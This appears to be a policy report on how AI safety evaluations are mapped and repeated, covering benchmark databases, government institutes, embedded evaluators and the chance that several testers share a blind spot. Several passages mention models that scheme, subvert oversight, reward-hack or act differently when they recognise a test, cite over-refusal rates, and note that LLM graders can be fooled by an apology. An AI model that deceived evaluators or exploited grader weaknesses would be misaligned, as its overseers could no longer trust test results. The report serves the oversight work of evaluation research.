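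The paper also gives a much lower figure, 7.2%, which is the share of the roughly 900 repeated pairs with any such disagreement. The two denominators differ partly because organizations can report the same benchmark with different metrics. HELM, for instance, reports MMLU-Pro with a separate metric for step-by-step reasoning, which the database does not compare with ordinary accuracy.

The rate of disagreement between testers evidently depends heavily on which results the database holds, so the 51.9% from June's small sample should not be taken as typical. On MMLU-Pro, a popular benchmark, only six of the 166 models with repeated results had scores that differed by more than the threshold. If all 166 were among the 181 groups, at most 21 groups could have exceeded the threshold, so many of these models must be outside the sample. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*,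 a later version of the project's website, reports a disagreement rate of 21% between parties.

Some individual scores differ widely between organizations. Three organizations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and the non-profit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But these two organizations may have tested different models, because Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes and the paper doesn't specify which ones they used.

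Other differences in scores come from the harness, the software that gives a model the questions and grades its answers. Two published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, differ because the testers used different harnesses. The service that runs a model can also change its output, but more than 98% of the results in Every Eval Ever do not identify the service.

Batzner and colleagues also re-ran fourteen HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the new scores with the official ones, question by question. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched, and random variation in the models' answers could explain the rest. On a test of matching product listings, the two runs had used different questions because the order of the data had changed. On a reasoning test, the official records for Pythia, an open model, contained only empty answers, all scored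 as zero. The new run produced real answers and slightly higher scores. A database that kept only one score for each model on each benchmark would hide this mistake.

### Missing settings

To find out why two scores differ, a tester needs to know how each organization ran the benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* checked for two basic settings, temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) and the maximum answer length. For AI agents, it also required the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits.

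Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required setting. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the agent results included the plan or the limits. For the 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers supplied none.

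When a setting is missing, someone can still rerun the benchmark with their own settings, but if the new score differs, nobody can tell whether the settings are responsible. An empty field also doesn't prove that the tester kept the setting secret, because software may have copied the score from a table and missed the settings elsewhere in the paper. If outsiders more often upload complete logs, these copying errors might explain part of the difference between developers and outsiders.

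The June check was also too strict about temperature, which is irrelevant to benchmarks that measure the probability a model assigns to each option instead of asking it to write an answer. The newer rules in EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* don't require temperature for those runs. They cover eight items, including the harness version and the part of the test set used, but accept any of several fields as evidence for each item. Under the new rules, 78% of 134,652 results lack at least one required item. Both the rules and the data changed, so the fall from 96.5% is not evidence that testers have become more open.

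The paper's low score for benchmark documentation mainly reflects missing documentation cards. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the 28 fields that the team looked for, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card in the database. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% complete for the rest.

### Results that only developers report

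Developers alone reported 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Developers' scores are hardest for outsiders to check on agentic benchmarks, where unconfirmed scores are most common and every result lacks some of the settings needed to repeat it.

The 0.8% describes results on named public benchmarks, but developers do much of their safety testing in other ways. Anthropic's trials of whether its model helps people with biological weapons, for example, have no public leaderboard. The figure therefore does not mean that outsiders do nearly all safety testing. Developers ran 68% of the system card evaluations that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted.

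The "safety" label is also narrow. It covers harm avoidance, toxicity and red-teaming, and human reviewers added several cybersecurity tests. The labeling instructions put alignment benchmarks under reasoning or "general", so the 0.8% leaves out some tests that a map of AI risks would include. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned the categories from the benchmarks' names alone, and at first filed JudgeBench, which tests AI models as graders, under law. The reviewers then changed 17 entries.

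### What the counts say about duplication

The database counts two tests as a repeat only if they use the same benchmark. By that measure it contains little repeated work, and some of the repeats are probably useful checks. If five organizations each ran a different cyberattack benchmark on one model, *Evaluation Cards* would show five pairs with one reporter each. A map that treated "cyberattack" as a single risk domain would record four repeats in five tests, a repetition rate of 80%. The 98.2% figure is therefore compatible with either a great deal of duplication within a risk domain or almost none.

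Like other maps, the database misses unpublished tests. If a developer runs a benchmark privately and an outsider later publishes a score for the same model, the database shows only one reporting organization. Some published results are missing too, because the database holds only what people contributed or software collected. It also leans towards English-language benchmarks and the largest models.

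The number of results is also a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone has tested a risk. A leaderboard that asks 400 models the same 500 toxicity questions adds 400 results. A team that spends a month studying one model's ability to deceive people might add one result, or none if it reports its findings in prose.

Repeating an ordinary benchmark is also cheap. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing the roughly 230,000 results in Every Eval Ever would cost up to $370,000, or about $1.60 each. The estimate excludes human graders, as well as agent tests, reasoning models and repeated runs, which need far more computing power. Duplicating that work would waste much more money than running MMLU a second time.

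### Every Eval Ever in 2026

Every Eval Ever, a repository of evaluation results, launched in February 2026. Each record includes who ran the test, the model, the settings, and what the score means. Contributors can leave fields blank, so the repository can accept older results that a stricter format would exclude. Each run gets its own identifier, and when two scores conflict, the repository keeps both. Real disagreements stay visible as a result, but anyone counting repeats has to find the duplicate records first.

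By mid-2026 the repository had gathered about 229,000 results from 31 reporting formats, covering more than 22,000 models. It best covers text-based tests of single models. It only partly supports tests that involve images, ratings by human users or groups of interacting agents.

Contributors can now also send their scores to model pages on Hugging Face, as EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains. Before submitting a score, the conversion tool checks the model's page and any pending submissions for a score on the same benchmark. It labels a matching score as already present and a different one as a conflict. So far it handles four benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the mathematics test GSM8K, none of which tests for a safety risk. The tool can prevent duplicate records, but it checks for them only after someone has run the benchmark,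 so it can't prevent repeated testing.

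## What government institutes and independent evaluators say they test

Government institutes and specialist evaluators describe much of the outside testing for severe risks in their own reports and announcements, and it never becomes a benchmark score in a public database. These documents often include details that system cards leave out, such as the terms on which the tester got access and what the developer could stop the tester from publishing. Those terms explain some of the blank cells in other maps.

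### Government institutes

AISI, the British institute, tests for a wide range of risks. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers chemistry and biology, cyberattack, safeguards, loss of control and effects on society. The report brings together research on more than 30 advanced systems, according to Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. AISI gets access through agreements with developers, and a company can release a system without an AISI test, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

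CAISI, the American institute, also relies on voluntary agreements. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department asked it to lead unclassified evaluations and to concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In September 2025 CAISI published results for three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST later reported a total of more than 40 evaluations, but that figure doesn't show which risks they covered.

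The EU's AI Office has a stronger legal position. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to check a developer's compliance or investigate a systemic risk, and request access to the model, including its source code. The Office is part of the European Commission, which gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. Having these powers does not mean the Office has tested a model. The work on manipulation that Founders Pledge funded for the Office is preparation for testing, so a map-maker can't learn anything from it about a particular model.

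Smaller institutes are most visible in joint exercises. Singapore's institute tested a Meta model with the American and British institutes, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the countries that took part in a later exercise on languages.

In the table, a dash means that the sources for that row name no model or published result.

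| Institute | Risk domains | Models named | Basis of access | What it publishes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Chemistry and biology, cyberattack, safeguards, loss of control, effects on society | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.2 | Agreements with developers | Trends report, research, summaries in system cards | Qiao and colleagues; developers' system cards |
| US CAISI | Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | Voluntary agreements; public models | Some evaluations, and a total count | NIST; US Commerce Department |
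| EU AI Office | The four risks in the code of practice: CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control | – | Legal power to evaluate | – | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| Singapore | Safety in different languages, AI agents | Llama 3.1 405B | Public model | Joint reports | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| Japan | Safety in different languages, AI agents | – | Joint exercises | Joint reports | Australian Department of Industry |
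| Australia | Safety in different languages, AI agents | – | Joint exercises | Joint reports | Australian Department of Industry |

The second column mixes different kinds of evidence. AISI's entry comes from published tests, and CAISI's comes mainly from its mandate. The AI Office's entry comes entirely from the risks it supervises, so the EU row would be blank if only published results counted.

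### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members changed the name after a 2025 meeting in San Diego and made the United Kingdom the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member, although it has a growing AI industry and its own testing bodies.

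In the first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B. They used GSM8K to test mathematics, SQuAD2.0 to test reading comprehension, and MMMLU to test general knowledge in several languages. If each institute ran all three benchmarks, six of the nine runs were repeats, a repetition rate of 67%.

That repetition was the purpose of the exercise. Technical staff met every week and recorded settings such as temperature and maximum answer length. They also used two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how well they worked together. The records let members examine whether scores differed because methods differed. The missing settings in *Evaluation Cards* usually prevent that comparison. But none of the three benchmarks measures a severe risk, so the exercise added no coverage of dangers such as cyberattacks.

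Later exercises came closer to actual harms. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led one that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and the Australian account lists every current member except the United States among the participants. The same three countries led another that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

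The network has since put more of its effort into guidance. In February 2026 it published points of consensus on automated evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the network met in Seoul in July, alongside a machine-learning conference, and that members discussed the latest evaluation science with companies and civil society groups. The network (NAAIMES) also published its best practice document that month. In it, NAAIMES (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI and expects both businesses and governments to need them.

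All of this aligns methods, in keeping with the network's stated purpose of building internationally recognised ways of measuring AI. Members may share out tasks within an exercise, but the network gives no member standing responsibility for a risk domain. If members divided the work by risk, one institute might test for cyberattack risks and the other nine would accept its results. Qiao and colleagues recommend starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and only gradually exploring mutual recognition of results.

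Members probably need to align their methods before they can divide the work, since no government will rely on a foreign test it doesn't understand. Even with aligned methods, AISI's agreement with a developer may not allow it to pass the findings to Kenya or France, and a government may want its own evidence about a threat to national security. Until members can rely on each other's results, an institute that wants evidence about a risk has to repeat the test.

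### Testing under contract

An independent evaluator usually needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outsiders tested GPT-5 on working autonomously for long periods, scheming, deception, subverting oversight, planning laboratory work, and offensive cybersecurity. METR measured the length of tasks the model could complete, and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measured practical knowledge of viruses. Some testers received versions without safeguards or could read the model's reasoning.

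Many of the same organizations had tested earlier models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI named as assessors the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. It had given assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar assessment of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, which covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

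OpenAI's page also quotes illustrative passages from its contracts, which allow evaluators to publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing. Output from any model version still unreleased at the time of publication counts as confidential. An evaluator who tested an early snapshot that was never released could therefore need permission to publish even after the finished model is on sale.

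The contract's terms are also confidential, so without OpenAI's permission, an evaluator bound by that passage could not tell readers which restrictions applied to its report. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and points to published work by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. Those reports show that approval is possible, but not how often OpenAI refused it or how often an evaluator decided not to ask.

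Some outside assessors review the developer's evidence and do little or no new testing. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it retrained versions of the model to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. Most outsiders lack the computing infrastructure for these experiments, so OpenAI asked assessors to critique its methods and results instead of running similar experiments themselves. OpenAI changed its procedure in response.

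METR has done the same for Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research. Anthropic had based this argument partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and broad questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative answer.

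METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release, including its own evaluations of the model. The review was useful because it exposed a weak argument for a conclusion that METR thought was right. A map should record the review separately from METR's evaluations, or the table will show it as a second test of the model.

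Other assessments don't fit a table of models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of any release. Entering the assessment in a model-by-risk table would leave out most of what METR examined.

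### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Testers have also begun to work inside the companies, for reasons given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). An evaluator who sees only the final version of a model, shortly before release, cannot observe what earlier versions did when the company used them internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. And a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

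This argument is strong for misaligned behaviour but weaker for some other risks. A biologist can learn a lot about what a model knows about viruses by questioning the final version. It is much harder for an outsider to judge whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its developers, because the evidence is in training records that only the company holds.

Anthropic announced the first of the new arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. The company is giving six METR staff employee-like access and says METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. It had pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises by AI companies.

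Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), and in practice this power can matter nearly as much as a veto.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how. The evaluators examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

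METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR used this right to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is far better than a silent omission because readers know where the gaps are. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check its judgement against the material most open to dispute.

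OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a non-profit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. All four publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had prepared for this in September by publishing four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The principles include time to fix problems before publication.

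Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for attempts by AI models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's agreement has the most detailed rules on disclosure.

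Apollo will publish two reports, according to the announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. This arrangement is much more open than the contract passages from 2025, which treated the terms themselves as secret.

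In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

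Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The table sets these agreements beside the work of SecureBio and Irregular, which mostly test models shortly before release.

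| Evaluator | What it examines | Models or systems | Access | Limits on publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company-wide risk, including the speed-up of AI research | Internal models and practices | Six staff, employee-like | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions | Anthropic |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in training; a further study of monitoring, agreed in outline | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Mowshowitz |
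| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Attempts to subvert controls | Public and unreleased models | Six staff for four months | Two reports; redactions, and attestation of staff conversations | Apollo Research |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal | Six weeks on site | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Transluce |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Training runs | Researchers on site | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's staff, some to the public | Mowshowitz |
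| SecureBio | Biological risk | GPT-5, GPT-6.2 Astra | Versions with and without safeguards | OpenAI's standard terms require its approval | OpenAI |
| Irregular | Cyberattack | o3, GPT-5 | Early versions | OpenAI's standard terms require its approval | OpenAI |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within the run OpenAI selected and may look for failures that the company's tests missed.

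All four of OpenAI's assessors study misaligned behaviour, so a map with a single column for that risk would put them in the same cell. Their questions overlap, but METR is studying one training run, Transluce is assessing the quality of OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire is examining the model's internal workings. None of the four agreements covers biological weapons or cyberattack, which OpenAI leaves to its other testing arrangements.

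Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. A strict classification might therefore count Goodfire's work as second-party testing.

The pilot also gives outside researchers less than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the actual terms much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with OpenAI in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details.

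### Work that leaves no public record

Some government testing is probably classified. The Commerce Department's description of CAISI covers unclassified evaluations, so a test that uses classified knowledge of weapons would have to happen under other arrangements. The government would not have to disclose the test or its result. A blank cell for nuclear weapons is therefore weaker evidence of a gap than a blank cell for bias, which academics can study and publish on.

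Private reports also keep some of evaluators' work out of public view. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a separate report for each of the four companies, and each company approved which of its non-public information could appear in the public version. The public report shows that METR assessed all four, but readers can't reconstruct everything METR told each company.

Restrictions on publishing results for internal models create a more predictable gap. Transluce might find a serious problem in an unreleased OpenAI model and report it to the board committee, but publish only its results for released models. Anyone coding the public report would then record a test of the released models and miss the most important test, which was of the internal model. Because Transluce has announced the restriction in advance, a careful map-maker can mark the internal model as "tested, result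 withheld".

Suppliers are harder to trace because an outside company may build the software environment for a test that the developer then runs and reports as its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* linked one vendor's evaluations to incidents at three AI companies. A map that credits each company with its own cyber tests would show three independent testers, even though a mistake by that vendor could affect all three.

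### The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries

In a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, Qiao and colleagues assess how well 24 countries are prepared to govern advanced AI. Countries did best on institutions and organization, and less well on technical safety and evaluation, on verification and compliance, and on accountability.

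| Indicator | Countries with "relatively stable arrangements" |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Red-teaming, system-level tests and audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Control over deployment | About one-fifth |

The researchers used public documents, mainly laws, official announcements and institutional websites, to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. From the answers, they placed the country in one of five tiers, from S down to D, on each of 22 indicators. Tiers S and A count as relatively stable arrangements. The cutoff was 31 August 2026, and records of actions such as enforcement go back to January 2024.

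On the red-teaming indicator, for example, a country reaches tier A if domestic institutions have published red-team results for specific models and results for a whole system or agent. Company system cards count as evidence. A country with one publication of each kind therefore gets the same credit as one whose institute has tested 30 systems, and it can get that credit from developers' tests of their own models. The indicator doesn't record which risks anyone tested.

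The tiers are also harder to reach on some indicators than on others. A country can get an A for standards by adopting an international standard as its own, taking part in the relevant international committee, and publishing a plan for further standards. It can get an A for control over deployment only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with strong powers that it has not yet needed to use cannot qualify. These rules may account for part of the difference between institutions and technical safety.

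Control over deployment is an odd indicator to include under technical safety and evaluation, because it concerns approvals and shutdowns more than testing. If "nearly half" means 11 countries, "fewer than 40%" means nine, and "about one-fifth" means five, the average for the three technical indicators in the table is 25/72, or 35%. Removing deployment control would raise it to 20/48, or 42%.

The published fractions imply an average of at least 58% for three of the four institutional indicators. This estimate leaves out one institutional indicator and one testing indicator, for which the text gives no comparable figures. Countries still seem better at building institutions than at testing, though by a smaller margin.

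Relying on public evidence is a more serious limit for studying testing than for studying law, because governments publish their laws but may keep evaluations secret. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that a "No" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they listed. They also chose countries partly based on how much public information was available, and 13 of the 24 have high incomes, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole. They say that researchers reviewed the evidence, but they don't report how often the coders agreed.

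The sample includes eight members of the international network. Taking part in one of the network's joint exercises helps a country meet conditions under safety research, benchmarks and international participation, because the rules allow the same fact to support different indicators. EU law also counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, although a single AI Office in Brussels has the power to test general-purpose models for all three.

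## What the maps together show about repetition and gaps

Differences in counting rules explain most of the apparent contradictions between the maps.

| Map | What it counted | Period | How it sorted the risks | Main sign of repetition | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauh and colleagues | 200+ published evaluations | 2018–2023 | Six areas of harm | 23% of representation and toxicity tests link gender to occupation | Audio, video, effects on people |
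| Yu and colleagues | 210 benchmarks | To early 2026 | State of knowledge about the risk | 79% rely mainly on pass/fail rates | Unforeseen behaviour |
| Li and colleagues | 40 benchmarks for AI agents | 2023 to March 2026 | Ten agent risks | 34 use a sandbox | Robustness |
| Prandi and colleagues | 194,955 questions in six benchmarks | To 2025 | The EU code's capabilities and tendencies | 61.6% of relevant questions concern made-up answers | Loss of control |
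| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 12 company frameworks | Versions in force in 2025 | Companies' own wording | 11 name biological or chemical weapons | Surveillance, intimate imagery |
| Hung and colleagues | 684 US federal documents | 2020 to January 2026 | 24 subdomains | 332 mention security weaknesses in AI | AI welfare, interacting agents |
| *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* | 519 evaluations in 75 system cards | To 2026 | By evaluator and funder, not by risk | The same evaluators recur across developers | Outside testing |
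| Reuel and colleagues | Results in 186 release reports and 248 later sources | 2018–2025 | Seven social impacts | Half of outside results concern sensitive content | Data and moderation labour |
| *Evaluation Cards* | 49,865 model-benchmark pairs | June 2026 release | 18 benchmark categories | 1.8% of pairs have several reporters | Most possible pairs have no score |

The top four rows count existing tests or questions. The frameworks and federal documents only name risks, and the last three rows count reported results.

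### Why the maps seem to contradict each other

Eleven of the twelve company frameworks name cyberattack at least in part, yet 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in *Evaluation Cards* have a single reporter. Both can be true because companies can work on the same risk without repeating each other's tests. If all eleven ran the same cyber benchmark, each on its own newest model, the database would record eleven different pairs with one reporter each, because the models differ.

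If a government institute then tests all eleven models with its own cyber benchmark, it repeats the companies' work at the level of the risk domain. But the database records 22 pairs, each still with one reporter.

The maps also give different figures for who does the testing, but these can both be correct because they cover different sets of results. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations in system cards, but they are the only reporters for just 0.8% of safety benchmark results. Suppose a card cites five private trials by the developer and two outside tests, and leaderboards and universities publish another 20 safety scores for the same model. The developer's share is 71% in the card and zero in a database of public scores.

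The maps conflict over loss of control because Prandi and colleagues sampled six general benchmarks. Their sample left out two tests that Li and colleagues describe: RepliBench, which has 86 tasks on self-replication, and a study that tested 13 models for resistance to shutdown in more than 100,000 trials. It also left out SecureBio's biology tests, although the company documents that Prandi and colleagues reviewed showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used them.

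### Gaps that recur and gaps that disappear

A gap is more believable when it appears in maps with different units and taxonomies, and less so when another map records plenty of work on the same risk.

| Possible gap | Maps that show it | Evidence of work on it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental cost | Rauh, Reuel, Hung and their colleagues | Rough estimates by outsiders | Real gap |
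| Conditions of data workers | Rauh and colleagues, Reuel and colleagues | Brief details in a few release reports | Real gap |
| Effects on users and society | Rauh and colleagues, Yu and colleagues | Some company trials with people | Real gap, of uncertain size |
| Robustness of AI agents | Li and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 261 federal documents mention capability or robustness | Tests lag behind policy |
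| Interacting agents | Hung and colleagues | At least nine benchmarks | Policy lags behind tests |
| Discrimination | Company frameworks | Hundreds of outside results | Scope of the frameworks |
| Weapons and cyberattack | Reuel and colleagues | Nearly every framework, many system cards | Artefact of the taxonomy |
| Loss of control | Prandi and colleagues | Several dedicated benchmarks | Artefact of the sample |
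| Audio and video | Rauh and colleagues | Few other maps record it | Unclear since 2023 |

The evidence for a gap is strongest for environmental harm from AI. Few tests measure it, developers report less about it than they used to, and only two of the 38 federal documents that mention it cover it well.

The row for interacting agents shows why a gap in one kind of map should be checked against another kind. Only nine federal documents mention these risks, but Li and colleagues describe at least nine benchmarks for them. In one benchmark, collusion between agents roughly doubled the rate of successful fraud. A funder who looked only at the federal documents might pay for another benchmark, although the gap is in the law.

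Similar labels can also make two different gaps look like the same one. "Labour" in the social-impact study and "devaluation of human effort" in the federal map concern different workers, so a gap in one is not evidence of a gap in the other.

The maps also aren't fully independent of each other. Reuel and colleagues took their seven dimensions from a 2023 taxonomy by Solaiman and others, and Rauh and colleagues drew on it when they built their own. If Solaiman's taxonomy left out a harm, both maps could have missed that harm. The studies of social impact and of benchmark scores also share their first three authors.

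### When a second test is worth having

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and any one test has a 0.3 chance of missing it. Three independent tests will all miss it with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. If every miss comes from one flaw that all three tests share, the probability that all three miss it is still 0.3.

For the cases in between, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) adapts a model that engineers use for backup systems that can fail together. If *p* is each tester's chance of a miss, and *β* is the share of those misses with a common cause, then

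chance that all *k* testers miss = *βp* + (1 − *βp*)*q*ᵏ

Here *q* is the chance that a tester misses the danger when the common cause is absent. It equals (*p* − *βp*) / (1 − *βp*), which keeps each tester's overall chance at *p*. With *p* = 0.3, the formula gives these results:

| Testers | No shared misses | Half of misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17.6% | 30% |
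| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 15.0% | 30% |

In the middle column, going from three testers to ten lowers the chance of a miss by only half a percentage point. The remaining 15% chance comes from a flaw the testers share, and only a tester without that flaw can reduce it.

Checking testers in pairs may not reveal the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole panel is wrong. In the example above, every pair could miss together 9% of the time, as independent testers would, but in the same cases, so that all three miss together 9% of the time instead of 2.7%.

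### How testers come to share flaws

The simplest way to repeat earlier work is to reuse its questions. Rauh and colleagues trace how the GPT-3 paper adapted an earlier test for bias in the sentiment of generated text. DeepMind then ran the analysis on its Gopher model with more prompts, and Google used the Gopher prompts to test PaLM 2 for toxicity. Reuse saves time and makes models easier to compare, but a group of people missing from the original prompts can stay missing each time the prompts are reused.

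Testers can also share a scoring rule. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, and only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. Two organizations could write completely different questions and still count a rude reply as one failure, the same as instructions for a serious crime.

Many organizations now use a language model to grade answers, so they share another source of error. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites research in which such graders overestimated the success of attacks three- to fourfold, depending on the model under attack. In another study it cites, adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. Organizations that use the same grader might therefore all misjudge a model that apologizes before giving harmful help.

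Choosing graders from different companies may not keep them from making the same mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* warns that models from different providers can fail together, and describes a study of more than 350 language models that found substantial dependence between their errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) recommends measuring shared error directly instead of inferring independence from a model's family or accuracy. Its method pairs each claim with its opposite. If two graders each accept both claims, they must share at least one mistake, which sets a minimum for their shared error even when no one knows the right answer.

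International work on common methods has the same drawback. When government institutes agree on settings and practices, differences in their scores are more likely to reflect differences between the models, but the institutes may also adopt one another's mistakes. The network's members still publish separately on unsettled questions. For example, the UK AI Security Institute points to a paper by Singapore's institute on testing whole AI systems. Such tests could expose failures that testing the model alone would miss.

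### The case for and against more repetition

The best argument for more repetition is that safety results vary widely. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* cites a study in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across benchmarks for over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. A developer that ran only one of those benchmarks could have honestly reported either figure, depending on which one it chose.

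Even rescoring old data can add information. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four automatic evaluators to the same 2,160 recorded attempts at tasks and compared them with human judgements. The evaluators had access to different information and erred in different directions, so none could replace another. But using several evaluators helps only if at least some of them are good at the task, and none of these four beat a simple baseline at judging whether an agent had followed policy.

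More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly reports a danger 10% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 10% with one test to 27% with three independent ones. A company that must investigate every alarm would then spend more time on false ones. However, a false alarm about a biological weapon usually does far less harm than a missed danger.

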